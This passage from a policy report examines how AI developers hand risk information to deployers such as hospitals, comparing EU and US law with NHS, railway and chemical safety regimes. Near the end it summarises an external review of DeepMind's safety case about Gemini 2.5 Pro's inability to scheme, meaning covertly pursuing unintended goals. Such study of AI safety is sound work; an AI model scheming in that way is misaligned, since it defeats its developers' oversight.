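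Warnings can be lost at each step of the supply chain. If the model's maker, the cloud service and the sepsis company each passed on 90% of the warnings that mattered, only 73% would reach the hospital. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address suppliers further up the chain, where what is passed on depends on each supplier's own contracts, and asks for official guidance. Until that exists, the proposal would leave the model's maker with no duty to the sepsis company under Article 25(4), even when the fault began in the model.

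The paper is more convincing on how suppliers should share information. A supplier should send some of it unprompted, especially news of updates, because the sepsis company cannot ask about a change it doesn't know about. The company should be able to request other information, for example while investigating an incident. Suppliers could publish general facts, share test results in confidence, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for either of the last two routes.

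For risk management, the paper suggests that suppliers state an input's intended purpose, the types of risk they have identified, any measures they have taken and the scope of their tests. This information would fill several columns of a register. The paper does not propose that suppliers state how likely each risk is or explain the reasoning behind it.

### What makers of general-purpose models disclose

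Article 53 places a separate duty on makers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025, they have had to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, but makers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can choose to sign, provides a standard form for meeting this duty. Its entries include the model's inputs and outputs, permitted uses, the kinds of system it suits, and the type and origin of training data. Some are only for regulators. Signatories also publish contact details and normally answer a builder's request for further information within 14 days. Schnurr considers the form a natural starting point for Article 25(4), but points out that it was written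 for all general-purpose models, so a high-risk system may need more.

Companies with the most advanced models have much more to do under the code's chapter on safety. They assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and write a report for each model. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce those risks. As with the sepsis tool's technical documentation, the customer sees only part of what the regulator sees.

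The sepsis company would benefit from the form because it builds on the model, but the hospital has no right to the form. If the form stated that the model handles abbreviations poorly, the nurses would learn this only if the sepsis company recognised that it mattered and put it in the instructions.

### US state laws

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, came closer than EU law to requiring a handover. It required deployers to complete an impact assessment, and developers to make available, as far as feasible, the documents a deployer would need for it. The law's examples included model cards and "other impact assessments", so a developer's own assessment was an obvious document to send. Developers also had to notify known deployers after discovering that a system had caused, or was likely to have caused, discrimination.

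Colorado's law had a narrower aim than the AI Act. It dealt with discrimination in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care, so a sepsis tool that missed patients of every group equally would not have raised that problem. It also protected trade secrets. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to design such a duty than as a guide to what developers in Colorado must do now.

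California and New York instead place their main duties on very large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require these companies to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also requires them to publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model.

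A hospital can read these documents like anyone else. But California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a model that sometimes adds a made-up allergy to a patient's summary would not appear in them. The sepsis company is also far too small for either law to apply to it, and neither law sets up a channel between a developer and the organisations that use its product.

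### Whether contracts can do the rest

Schnurr gives the main reasons for leaving the details to contracts. The parties already deal with each other, know which facts matter in their case, and can change an agreement faster than a legislature can change a law. A statute could hardly specify, for example, that 95% of scores must use readings less than an hour old. Companies that help their customers comply should also win more business. A broad legal right to information could overwhelm suppliers with speculative requests and delay answers to urgent ones.

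These arguments are strongest when both sides can negotiate. Schnurr concedes that differences in power and information may prevent the parties from settling everything, and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most. A small hospital is in a weak position from the start. If it buys predictive AI from its records vendor, as most US hospitals that use such AI do, changing supplier may mean replacing the software the whole hospital runs on, so threatening to buy elsewhere gives it little bargaining power.

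Hospitals would still lack information even if they could bargain better. Even a large hospital will not think to ask for the results of a test with delayed readings if it does not know the company ran one. The company's lawyers have no reason to mention the results in a negotiation about price and uptime.

EU legislators accepted a version of this argument for providers and their suppliers. Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as a duty that the two parties cannot waive, although they can decide how to fulfil it. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for their contracts. Providers and deployers have no equivalent, even though a hospital buying from a large records vendor may be in at least as weak a bargaining position as a company buying from a model's maker.

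A reasonable division would leave the numbers and procedures to contracts, and give every deployer of a high-risk system a legal right to the information about limitations and failure modes that Article 25(2) reserves for new providers. Providers already have to identify these for their own risk management, so the extra work would mainly be protecting secrets and answering questions. The Act contains no such right, so a hospital that wants this information has to ask for it before signing, while it can still refuse to buy.

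## How other safety fields hand over risks

England's health service, Europe's railways and the chemical industry already have rules for passing a risk from a supplier to a user. Each set of rules specifies what the supplier hands over, what the user must do with it, and how problems are reported back to the supplier.

### Health software in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two safety standards for software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software. Both were introduced in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018.

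Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinician trained in digital safety as clinical safety officer and keeps a hazard log, similar to a risk register. It also prepares a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the product is acceptably safe. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the manufacturer must share the safety case report with any organisation that deploys the product. The report covers the risks, the controls built into the software, and any controls the manufacturer has transferred to the user.

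The hazards handed over can make up a good part of the total. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report* identified 34 potential hazards in sending patients' referrals and classed nine of them as implementation issues, to be dealt with by whoever installs the system.

Under DCB0160, the hospital then builds its own safety case on top of the manufacturer's. Suppliers can make this easier. For example, Concentric Health, which sells software for recording patients' consent to treatment, provides a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* that lists the company documents the hospital should review. The hospital adds its own hazard log, covering local factors, local controls and the residual risk, and updates it while the product is in use. Similarly, for a national bookings and referrals system, NHS England's *Clinical safety* tells suppliers and care providers to copy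 any risk transferred to them into their own logs and carry out the stated mitigation.

A manufacturer prepares one safety case for all its customers, so it completes the safety case without waiting for any particular hospital to agree. The hospital must assess what it receives, but the manufacturer may never learn whether the hospital considered a transferred risk control practical. The manufacturer does receive incident reports and must take them into account, and both sides must reassess the risks when the product changes.

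The standards also apply to AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical record. NHS England's 2025 guidance on these tools calls for both safety cases. Suppose the manufacturer lists a wrong dose in the draft as a hazard and transfers the control to the clinic, whose doctors must read every note before saving it. If reading a note takes a minute, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day needs an extra half hour each day. The clinic's safety case should address whether its doctors have that time, because only the clinic knows.

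NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists AI and "ambient voice technologies", its term for tools of this kind, among the technologies whose risks the standards do not adequately address. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, but called for better monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for ignoring the rules. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation on revising both standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

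Both standards remain in force meanwhile. They are called mandatory, but NHS England says health bodies must "have regard to" the present versions, which is a weaker duty than having to comply. Parliament has since created a duty to comply, which took effect in July 2025 and since February 2026 can be extended to software suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers.

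### How often English hospitals complete the handover

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues were the first to count how many tools had both safety cases, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. In early 2025 they sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 204 replied and 178 said how many digital tools they used. The total was 14,747, with a product counted once for each organisation that used it.

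Only 17.3% of the tools with usable data had both safety cases, and 70.1% had neither. A further 8.7% had only the manufacturer's, so the handover had stopped halfway. Another 4.6% had only the hospital's, which means that the hospital had assessed the product without the manufacturer's case on record. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question.)

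The average organisation had both safety cases for 34.7% of its tools, twice the share for all tools combined, so the organisations with the most tools must have had both for a smaller share of theirs. Thirteen organisations had both for every tool they used, but none of these had more than 50 tools, while the average hospital trust had 107.

These figures measure paperwork rather than danger, since a tool may be safe without a safety case, and a safety case may have been copied from another hospital. Some manufacturers had probably written safety cases that hospitals never asked for or failed to file. One organisation replied that it did not request the DCB0129 documents when buying software, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that it kept no record of them. For a handover, a safety case that the hospital does not have on file is much the same as one that was never written,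 because staff cannot look up which controls were transferred.

The count is also uncertain, because trusts disagreed about which tools the standards cover. Some reported three tools and others more than a thousand. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services and would gain if hospitals took the standards more seriously, but the numbers came from the organisations' own replies. Oskrochi and colleagues describe non-compliance as a breach of minimum legal requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the weaker duty that NHS England describes.

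Even so, definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. No central body monitors compliance, and safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of manufacturers' reports, and a way for hospitals to share their own assessments and warn one another about incidents. Without these, two hospitals using the same product may each spend weeks discovering the same hazard.

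### Railways

European railways have a stricter rule about when a risk has been handed over. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how to assess the risks of a significant change to the railway, such as new signalling. The organisation making the change, called the proposer, is usually a train operator, a track owner, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. The proposer first writes down every participant's tasks. It also keeps a record of each hazard, the safety measures, the assumptions behind the assessment, and who is in charge of controlling the hazard.

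Under Annex I of the regulation, a participant that cannot control a hazard alone must tell another participant that can help, and the two look for a solution together. Under point 4.2, the first participant can record the hazard as controlled only when the other has evaluated the risk and "the solution is agreed by all concerned". Sending a document or getting a signature from someone who has not assessed the risk is therefore not enough.

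In an invented example, a manufacturer supplies cameras that detect cars stuck on a level crossing. A dirty lens could hide a car, and the manufacturer cannot clean cameras along hundreds of kilometres of track, so it asks the track owner to clean them every two weeks. The track owner finds that its crews visit each crossing only every six weeks, and that in winter salt from the road can cover a lens within days, so cleaning alone will not work. The two companies agree that the camera will test its own lens and report dirt, and that trains will slow down at the crossing until a crew arrives. The manufacturer can mark the hazard as controlled only after this agreement. If it had just written "clean every two weeks" in the manual, the record would have looked complete even though the danger remained.

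The rule gives the sender a reason to follow up when a transfer goes unanswered. Before the change is accepted, the proposer must declare in writing that all identified hazards are under control, so one unanswered transfer can delay the whole project. If the participants cannot agree, the proposer must find a solution, but point 1.1.5 forbids giving anyone a safety requirement beyond their responsibility and control.

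The developer in the recruitment audit would have struggled to meet that last provision, because the developer relied on recruiters for oversight but did not let them change a score.

Anyone who finds a safety measure inadequate must tell whoever proposed it, who must tell whoever is responsible for carrying it out. That participant must then warn everyone affected, as far as it knows who they are, including the users of other existing systems that rely on the same measure. If the track owner in the example found that the lens test missed thin ice, the manufacturer would have to warn the other railways that had bought the camera.

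Once the system is running, the train operator or track owner takes over the hazard record and keeps it up to date. The manufacturer's conditions for safe use go with the record, because the regulation requires that they pass to whoever must show that the new equipment works safely with the rest of the railway. Another country can rely on an earlier safety assessment only if the proposer shows that the system will operate under the same conditions. For example, a camera approved for a mild climate would need further work before a railway used it in northern Sweden.

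In practice, most changes never go through the full process, which involves an independent assessor and applies only to changes that the proposer judges significant. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025), in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, a report for the EU's rail agency, say that fewer than 5% of changes are judged significant. Companies tend to concentrate on showing that a change is not significant, often because of the cost and time involved in the full process. Michiels and Spanhoff also say that a large majority of companies struggle to understand the method and apply it correctly.

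These findings come partly from a 2017 survey with few respondents. The agency, having issued more than 200 safety certificates since 2019, considers the survey's conclusions still mostly valid. Michiels and Spanhoff think the process in Annex I is clear and do not propose changing it. They see the main problem as how companies understand risk and decide which changes count, and they suggest simpler rules and better training.

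### Chemicals

The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 covers a much longer supply chain, in which a chemical maker may have thousands of customers and not know most of them. Its approach is to describe the conditions for using a substance safely.

A company has to assess the safety of any substance it makes or imports in quantities of at least 10 tonnes a year. According to reachonline.eu's *Annex I*, the assessment compares the harm the substance could do with the known or reasonably foreseeable exposure, given the working conditions and protective measures. If the substance is hazardous, the company writes exposure scenarios. Each scenario sets out the conditions for a particular use, such as how long workers may handle the substance and what ventilation they need. The company attaches the scenarios to the safety data sheet it sends to business customers.

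The conditions often involve quantities that a customer can measure. Suppose workers can safely breathe air with an average of 100 milligrams of a solvent per cubic metre over an eight-hour day. In the supplier's scenario, the air beside the machine contains 120 milligrams, but each worker spends only four hours there and breathes clean air for the other four, so the average is 60. In a workshop where staff stay beside the machine all eight hours, the average is 120, which is too high. If the workshop installs an extractor that removes half the vapour, the average falls back to 60. Some suppliers include a method for making such adjustments, known as scaling, so that customers can check whether different conditions are equally safe.

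A customer whose use falls outside the scenario can change its process to meet the conditions, switch to another substance or supplier, or tell the supplier about its use in writing and ask for an assessment. For a registered substance, the supplier must respond within a month or before the next delivery, whichever is later. If the supplier cannot support the use because of the danger to health or the environment, it must give its reasons in writing to the customer and the European Chemicals Agency.

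The customer can instead do its own assessment of the use and notify the agency. This takes more work but suits a company that wants to keep its process secret from its supplier. Companies that use less than a tonne of the substance a year are exempt from the full report, but they still have to consider the risk and take suitable precautions.

REACH obliges the customer to apply suitable measures, but a customer that stays within the conditions does not have to sign anything or reply. The supplier of the solvent may therefore never find out whether the workshop bought its extractor.

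Article 34 of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires anyone in the supply chain who obtains new information about a substance's hazardous properties to pass it to their supplier, even if it concerns a use the supplier hasn't assessed. Customers must also report anything that casts doubt on the recommended safety measures for an assessed use. When such information changes the risk or the precautions, the supplier must revise the safety data sheet without delay and send it to everyone it supplied in the previous 12 months. Companies must keep their records for at least ten years after they last supply or use the substance, compared with the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

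### Several suppliers on one hospital network

All three systems are easiest to apply when one party hands a known risk to another. They can be harder to apply to a hospital network, because a heart monitor, a drug pump and a software update may each be safe alone but cause trouble together. The first edition of IEC 80001-1 (2010), an international standard for networks that include medical devices, describes a responsibility agreement between the hospital, the device makers and the suppliers of other equipment. The agreement names the person who manages the risk and lists the documents and technical help that each company will provide.

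The hospital takes the lead because only it knows everything on its network. The hospital and its suppliers can decide in advance who will investigate a fault involving more than one supplier's products, which helps with risks that no supplier could have disclosed. But an international standard is not binding by itself, so a large supplier can refuse to sign an agreement.

### The three systems compared

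| | Health software in England | Railways | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes to the user | A safety case report, including transferred controls | The hazard, with its safety requirements and conditions of use | A safety data sheet with exposure scenarios |
| Who has to accept it | The hospital assesses it, but the manufacturer need not wait for an answer | The receiver evaluates the risk, and all concerned agree on a solution | Nobody signs, but the user must meet the conditions or take another permitted route |
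| What comes back | Reports of incidents | Notice that a safety measure is inadequate, which also goes to others who rely on it | New information on hazards, and doubts about the recommended measures |
| What happens on change | Both sides revise their safety cases | A significant change goes through the whole process | The supplier sends a revised sheet to recent customers, and users check their conditions again |
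| Who checks | No central body monitors compliance | An independent assessor, for significant changes | National authorities |

The railway rule gives the best assurance that a particular risk has an owner, but it is slow and requires two organisations to talk to each other. The chemical rules can reach thousands of customers because nobody has to negotiate. England's standards are in between, with a separate assessment at each hospital but no agreement between the two sides.

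### What would still work for AI

These fields have advantages that AI developers often lack. Engineers can list most of the ways a brake or a solvent can cause harm. The products change slowly, and people use them for a limited range of purposes. Some of the rules depend more on these advantages than others.

A declaration that all identified hazards are under control means less for an AI system than for ordinary software, because the list of hazards is likely to be less complete. The difference is smaller than it looks, because ordinary software can also have faults that go unnoticed for years. Oskrochi and colleagues cite one in a widely used calculator of patients' heart risk that went undiscovered from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. A duty to report an unlisted hazard when it appears, and to warn everyone else who may have it, helps in such cases. The chemical and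 railway rules both contain such duties, which don't require a complete list of hazards at the start.

The railway acceptance rule also applies to one hazard at a time, so a developer and a deployer can agree on how to handle one hazard now and add others later. But the rule requires a receiver that can evaluate the risk, so the developer has to describe each hazard and supply the related test results and assumptions, and the deployer needs someone who can interpret them.

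It would not work for every developer. One with 500 customers and 20 shared hazards would need 10,000 agreements, and the maker of a popular chatbot might need millions. A company that sells a specialised tool to a few dozen hospitals could manage it, perhaps by discussing the hazards once with a group of them and then covering only local differences with each. The chemical approach is more realistic for mass-market models. The developer would publish conditions for common uses, and a customer that goes beyond them would have to tell the developer or make its own assessment.

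Frequent updates are harder to accommodate. If a full assessment takes six weeks and a developer releases a new version every month, the assessment will always describe an old version, unless customers can keep that version until they have accepted the new one. REACH lets a supplier use one assessment for a group of substances if their structure makes them likely to behave alike. AI developers can't safely do the same, because two versions of a model can share almost all of their design and still behave differently, as the GPT-4o update showed.

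The railways' test for a significant change could help decide which AI updates need a closer look. The proposer considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether anyone can monitor it, and whether it can be reversed. The proposer also has to consider recent small changes together, which matters for software that changes a little every week. But the railways' experience is a warning about letting developers apply the test to their own updates, because they will have the same reasons as a railway company to find very few of them significant.

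Measurable conditions are hardest to apply to open-ended use. A workshop can measure solvent in the air, and the calculation works because doubling the time roughly doubles the exposure. A narrow AI system that reads numbers can have similar conditions, such as a maximum age for its data. But a law firm has no comparable instrument for checking whether its questions to a general-purpose model are still like those in the developer's tests, and a small change in wording may produce a very different answer. The customer would still have a duty to report a new use, but might not realise that its use was new.

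Britain's railways may soon provide some direct experience. Railway News' *ORR Launches Safe AI Plan 2026 for UK Rail and Roads* reports that the country's rail regulator will update its guidance on the railway method as part of an AI plan. The plan's areas of interest include automated train scheduling.

Better rules will not help much if organisations can ignore them. England's standards already give developers and deployers clear duties, yet most of the tools in the survey had no safety case from either. Whoever adapts these methods to AI will also have to decide who checks that a handover took place, and what happens to a system if it did not. A hospital could start by not using a new tool until it has the developer's assessment on file and has finished its own.

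## How a handover for an AI system could work

A developer can promise that the residual risk from its AI system will stay within a stated limit if certain conditions of use hold, but not that the system will be safe wherever anyone uses it. In a handover, the developer gives the deployer this promise, and the deployer becomes responsible for maintaining those conditions.

### The conditional promise

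Software engineers call this kind of promise an assume-guarantee contract. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes one for an AI agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a separate policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee is that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. The agent's developer can test the guarantee before release, but only the company that runs the agent can make sure the policy service works.

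For the sepsis tool, A could have two parts. At least 95% of scores must use readings less than an hour old, and nurses who check patients by hand must catch at least half of the cases that the tool misses. In the company's tests, the tool missed 20% of sepsis cases when readings were recent and 50% when they were late. If 5% are late, it misses

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 50% = 21.5%

of cases. Nurses catch half of those, so about 11 of every 100 cases go unnoticed, and that is R. On the hospital's night shift, where a third of readings are late, the figure is 15.

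The company has not broken its promise on the night shift, because "If A, then R" remains true when A is false, whatever happens to the patients. Somebody therefore has to notice when A fails. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add this to the contract by requiring an alarm when A fails. A developer can check before release that R holds whenever A does, but it cannot check A until it knows where the software will run, so that check has to continue during use. When two organisations are involved, they also need an agreed way to reassess the risk after the alarm, because the one that notices the failure may be unable to repair it.

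The alarm can also miss a failure. Sokolsky and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a small program that calculates distance travelled from a list of GPS positions, one to a line. If a new sensor adds altitude to each line, the first version reads the altitude as a time and the monitor soon raises a stream of alarms, while the second ignores the extra number and works correctly. If the line breaks disappear, the first version still works, but the second reads only the first position and gives a wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because it checks the data only after the program has read it.

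The sepsis tool could fail in the same way. If it calculates a reading's age from when a nurse typed it in, a temperature taken at midnight and entered at 3 a.m. looks new. The tool's own monitor would then show that the hospital was meeting the condition. The hospital could find the error by comparing the entry times with the times stored on its bedside monitors, which the company cannot see.

R is also less certain than the formula suggests. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that, for components that learn from data, such contracts record assumptions and intended properties but are not guarantees by themselves. The company's 20% and 50% figures come from pre-release tests and have all the limits of those tests.

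### The register before and after handover

The handover begins before the hospital signs the contract, while it can still refuse to buy. The company sends its risk register, including the condition each rating depends on, the test results, the safeguards it rejected and the name of each risk's owner. One entry covers missed alerts, and another covers the written summaries, which a general-purpose model generates.

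The hospital checks the register against its own wards. In a month-long silent trial, 3% of readings are late during the day and 33% at night. Staff look for the night-shift problem from the start because the condition is in the register. In the earlier example, they discovered it only after the alarms were live.

A nurse and an engineer then check whether staff could carry out each safeguard. The company expects nurses to compare every summary with the full record. With 15 alerts a night and six minutes for each comparison, this would take an hour and a half, at computers that nurses already queue to use. In the company's tests, one summary in 100 contained a serious mistake, so without the comparison a nurse would receive a wrong summary about once a week.

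For every line, a named person at the hospital accepts the risk, accepts it with changes or refuses it. The company may record a risk as handed over only after that person has assessed it and agreed. The same rule applies on Europe's railways. The chief nurse accepts the first line with changes.

| Missed alert | Company's entry before handover | Shared entry after handover |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool gives no alert although a patient is developing sepsis | Unchanged |
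| Cause | Recent readings are missing from the record | Night nurses share two computers and enter readings at the end of a round |
| Conditions of use | 95% of scores use readings less than an hour old; nurses catch half of the missed cases | The first condition holds by day and fails at night; the second is still unmeasured |
| Evidence | The tool misses 20% of cases with recent readings and 50% with late ones | The company's figures and the silent trial |
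| Likelihood | 2 out of 5 | 2 by day, 4 at night |
| Severity | 5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Safeguards | A notice about old readings; checks by hand | The same, with two more computers on order |
| Rejected safeguard | Withholding the score when readings are late, which left too many patients without one | The hospital agrees with the company's decision |
| Residual risk | About 11 in 100 cases unnoticed, if the conditions hold | About 10 by day; 15 at night until 1 March |
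| Owner | The head of product safety, for the software; nobody yet at the hospital | The head of product safety, for the software; the senior night nurse, for prompt entry |
| Review | When the software changes | Also when late readings exceed 5% in a week by day, or at night after 1 March |

The company's limit of 11 does not apply at night, because its condition isn't met then. Switching the tool off would probably make matters worse, since nurses would have to find every case alone. The two sides instead agree on a temporary limit of 15, the figure the company's tests predict for readings this late, and set a deadline for fixing the computer problem.

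The second condition is harder to check because the tool misses only about two cases a month at this hospital. After a year, the hospital would have about 24 missed cases from which to estimate how often its nurses catch them. If the nurses had caught half, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The register should record this uncertainty instead of treating the condition as met.

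The chief nurse refuses the second line.

| Wrong summary | Company's entry before handover | Shared entry after handover |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A summary leaves out or invents an important fact, such as an allergy | Unchanged |
| Cause | The general-purpose model misreads the record | Also, doctors here use abbreviations that the company did not test |
| Condition of use | A nurse compares each summary with the full record | The hospital cannot meet it at night |
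| Evidence | Serious mistakes in 1% of test summaries | Serious mistakes in 3 of 200 local summaries |
| Likelihood | 2 out of 5, with the comparison | 4 out of 5, without it |
| Severity | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Safeguard | The nurse's comparison | The company switches summaries off for this hospital |
| Residual risk | Low, if nurses make the comparison | None while summaries are off |
| Owner | The head of product safety, for the model; nobody yet for the comparison | The head of product safety, for keeping summaries off |
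| Review | When the model changes | When the company can show the source beside each statement |

The company had treated the nurse's comparison as a safeguard, and it learns from the refusal that at least one hospital could not have carried out the comparison.

### From the first month to the end of support

Each month the hospital sends the company a few summary figures: confirmed sepsis cases, how many set off an alert, what staff did after each alert, and the share of late readings. It also describes any near misses. The company sends back combined results from all its hospitals and tells the hospitals when any of them changes a shared rating. The contract requires the hospital to keep its logs for two years, because confirming a decline can take more than a year.

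In month six, a nurse recognises sepsis in a patient for whom the tool gave no alert. The patient recovers, making the event a near miss. The hospital's safety officer finds that when the patient changed wards two hours earlier, the records software assigned a new visit number, so the tool treated the patient as a new arrival with no past readings. A pulse that had risen all afternoon looked like a single high value. Neither side had listed this risk in its register.

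The officer reviews the 60 sepsis cases since the launch. Nine of the patients had changed wards shortly before they fell ill, and the tool missed five of them. At its usual miss rate of 20%, it would miss five or more out of nine only about 2% of the time. This is a good reason to call the company, but it isn't proof, because the officer went looking for the pattern after seeing one case.

The company reruns the five missed cases with the earlier readings restored, and the tool catches three of them. The hospital could not have run this test, and the company had no way of learning about the changes of ward on its own. The company adds the hazard to its register and warns its 40 other hospitals, 11 of which number visits in the same way. It proposes that, until a repair is ready, nurses take two sets of readings in the first hour after a patient moves. Each hospital has to decide whether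 its nurses can do that.

The company delivers the repair in month eight as a new version. It gives 30 days' notice, lists the register lines that the update affects and says which tests it has repeated. The hospital runs the new version silently beside the old one before accepting it. The agreement lets the company install urgent security fixes immediately, but both sides must review them afterwards. Hospitals have little guidance for this stage. *Framework for quality assurance*, from Norway's Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet), lists the validation of new versions of products already in use among the needs it has yet to address.

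When the company decides to end support, it gives a year's notice. After that year, nobody at the company will repair the software, so every entry in the register assigned to someone there loses its owner. The hospital has to find new owners or retire the tool. If the hospital takes over development, it may become the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. In any case, it needs a final copy of the register and nurses who can still recognise sepsis without an alert.

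### The Responsible Handover framework

Sense about Science, a British charity, has published the Responsible Handover framework, a set of questions to guide the conversation between the person who proposes an AI tool and the person who adopts it. The questions fall under five headings: the tool's purpose, its data, its assumptions, whether it is good enough, and its documentation. Many of the questions come in pairs, such as one about the model's assumptions and one about whether the adopter has understood them. Others cover who will fix a drop in performance, whether there is a rollback plan, and how new versions will be delivered.

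The framework addresses the gradual loss of information over several steps. In *Scientists publish handover script to guard against AI technology harm*, Duckett describes a statistician who gives a tool to a researcher without its training data or assumptions, so the researcher cannot test it as rigorously. The researcher then adapts the tool and passes it to an app developer without explaining the changes, and the clinician who finally uses it knows the least about it. England has standards for health software, which the charity overlooks when it warns, according to the same article, that there are no rules for developing and rolling out such software safely.

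Most of the framework's questions would help the sepsis company and the hospital. But its final question is whether the parties are confident in the handover as a whole, so they could overlook one worrying risk because their general impression is good. The framework does not require a named person to accept or refuse each risk, or specify what the adopter must send back and how often.

The charity's guidance was available by October 2024, when the NHS R&D Forum announced it in *Responsible Handover of AI Framework and Guidance* (2024). No published study seems to have tested whether organisations that use it avoid more harm than others. RAIUK (2025) also reports little evidence about how people use responsible-AI toolkits in general or whether the toolkits remain effective, and warns of "superficial compliance".

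The closest thing to practical experience comes from Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical research. Its guidance on AI tools for this work includes a "responsible handover framework" with similar headings. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* reports that some developers published more information after Cochrane contacted them, but does not say how many. Reviewers rely mainly on public information, so they can complete this kind of handover without the developer's involvement. Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* gives three possible outcomes: proceed, proceed with mitigations, or do not proceed. It also suggests that reviewers consider rejecting a tool if its developer does not answer questions.

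Cochrane is testing the tools across about 15 reviews and has decided in advance when to stop using one. It will drop a tool for selecting studies if the tool finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that percentage is below 95%. The tests will show which tools work, but they won't show whether the framework helps people choose them. Still, a hospital could copy the method by agreeing with the company before launch on which results would make the hospital stop using the sepsis tool.

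### Norway's guidance for hospitals

The Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) uses the word "handover" for a step inside the hospital. Its *Report on quality assurance* (2025) describes six phases for health organisations, from describing a problem to operating an AI system. According to its *Requirements specification*, the hospital must demand enough documentation from the manufacturer to assess performance, trustworthiness and safety before it signs a contract. *Introduce and quality assure an AI system* then sets out a new risk assessment, any measures needed as a result, testing and clinical validation. Finally, *Handover with operational and management plan* (2025) describes the handover itself. Once staff have finished testing and training and every role has been assigned, the hospital transfers responsibility to the team that will run the system.

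The hospital would still need this internal step if it had an agreement with the company. Purchasing and IT staff negotiate the sepsis contract, but the night nurses have to keep the readings up to date. If nobody tells the nurses about the 95% condition, the hospital has accepted a duty that the staff who must carry it out do not know about. Helsedirektoratet's *Roles and responsibilities* gives the example of Vestre Viken Hospital Trust, which has appointed radiologists with expertise in its AI system.

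The Norwegian guidance covers the return of information more briefly. Helsedirektoratet's *Logging and incident management* notes that suppliers of medical devices must collect feedback from users and that hospitals must report serious incidents. If performance falls, the hospital can request an update, phase the system out or buy another. The directorate does not describe a register that the hospital and supplier both maintain. The steps are sensible, and the directorate planned to gather experience with the guidance, but it does not appear to have published an evaluation of their effect.

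### Safety cases kept up to date

A safety case, like those in England's health service, can include a commitment to act if a stated condition is met. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, where the scope includes the assumptions under which the argument holds. In the paper's sketch for an advanced AI model, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case. With such a rule, a deployer would know when to stop relying on an old assessment.

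In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a safety case that developers, regulators and auditors share and update with results from testing and operation. A public registry would keep each version. They illustrate this approach with a government system for evaluating tenders, but do not compare it with any alternative. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective in any industry, although most practitioners believe they are.

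*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much a published safety case can leave out. It describes how six people, with limited contact with Google DeepMind, spent about four person-months examining the company's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both a skilled human's ability to act unnoticed and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked them.

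Several of the gaps they found concern A, the conditions. Google did not explain how long its safety case would remain valid or what behaviour would invalidate it. These omissions matter because developers have reason to increase a model's awareness of its situation, which makes the model more useful. Google also did not specify whether "the model" included memory and tools, or which of its roughly 185,000 employees might use it. It listed doubts about its own argument but did not estimate the risk those doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

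The reviewers praised the argument's clarity and the decision to publish it, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The case covered use inside the company, so it involved no handover to another organisation. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find important omissions, but it did not test whether anyone keeps such a case up to date or whether doing so prevents harm.

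### Hard cases

The maker of a general-purpose model may have thousands of deployers, so it would have to publish conditions of use, as chemical suppliers do, instead of agreeing a register with each. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that an organisation that builds a system on such a model may have no control over a third party's updates to it. The sepsis company therefore has to test each version itself.

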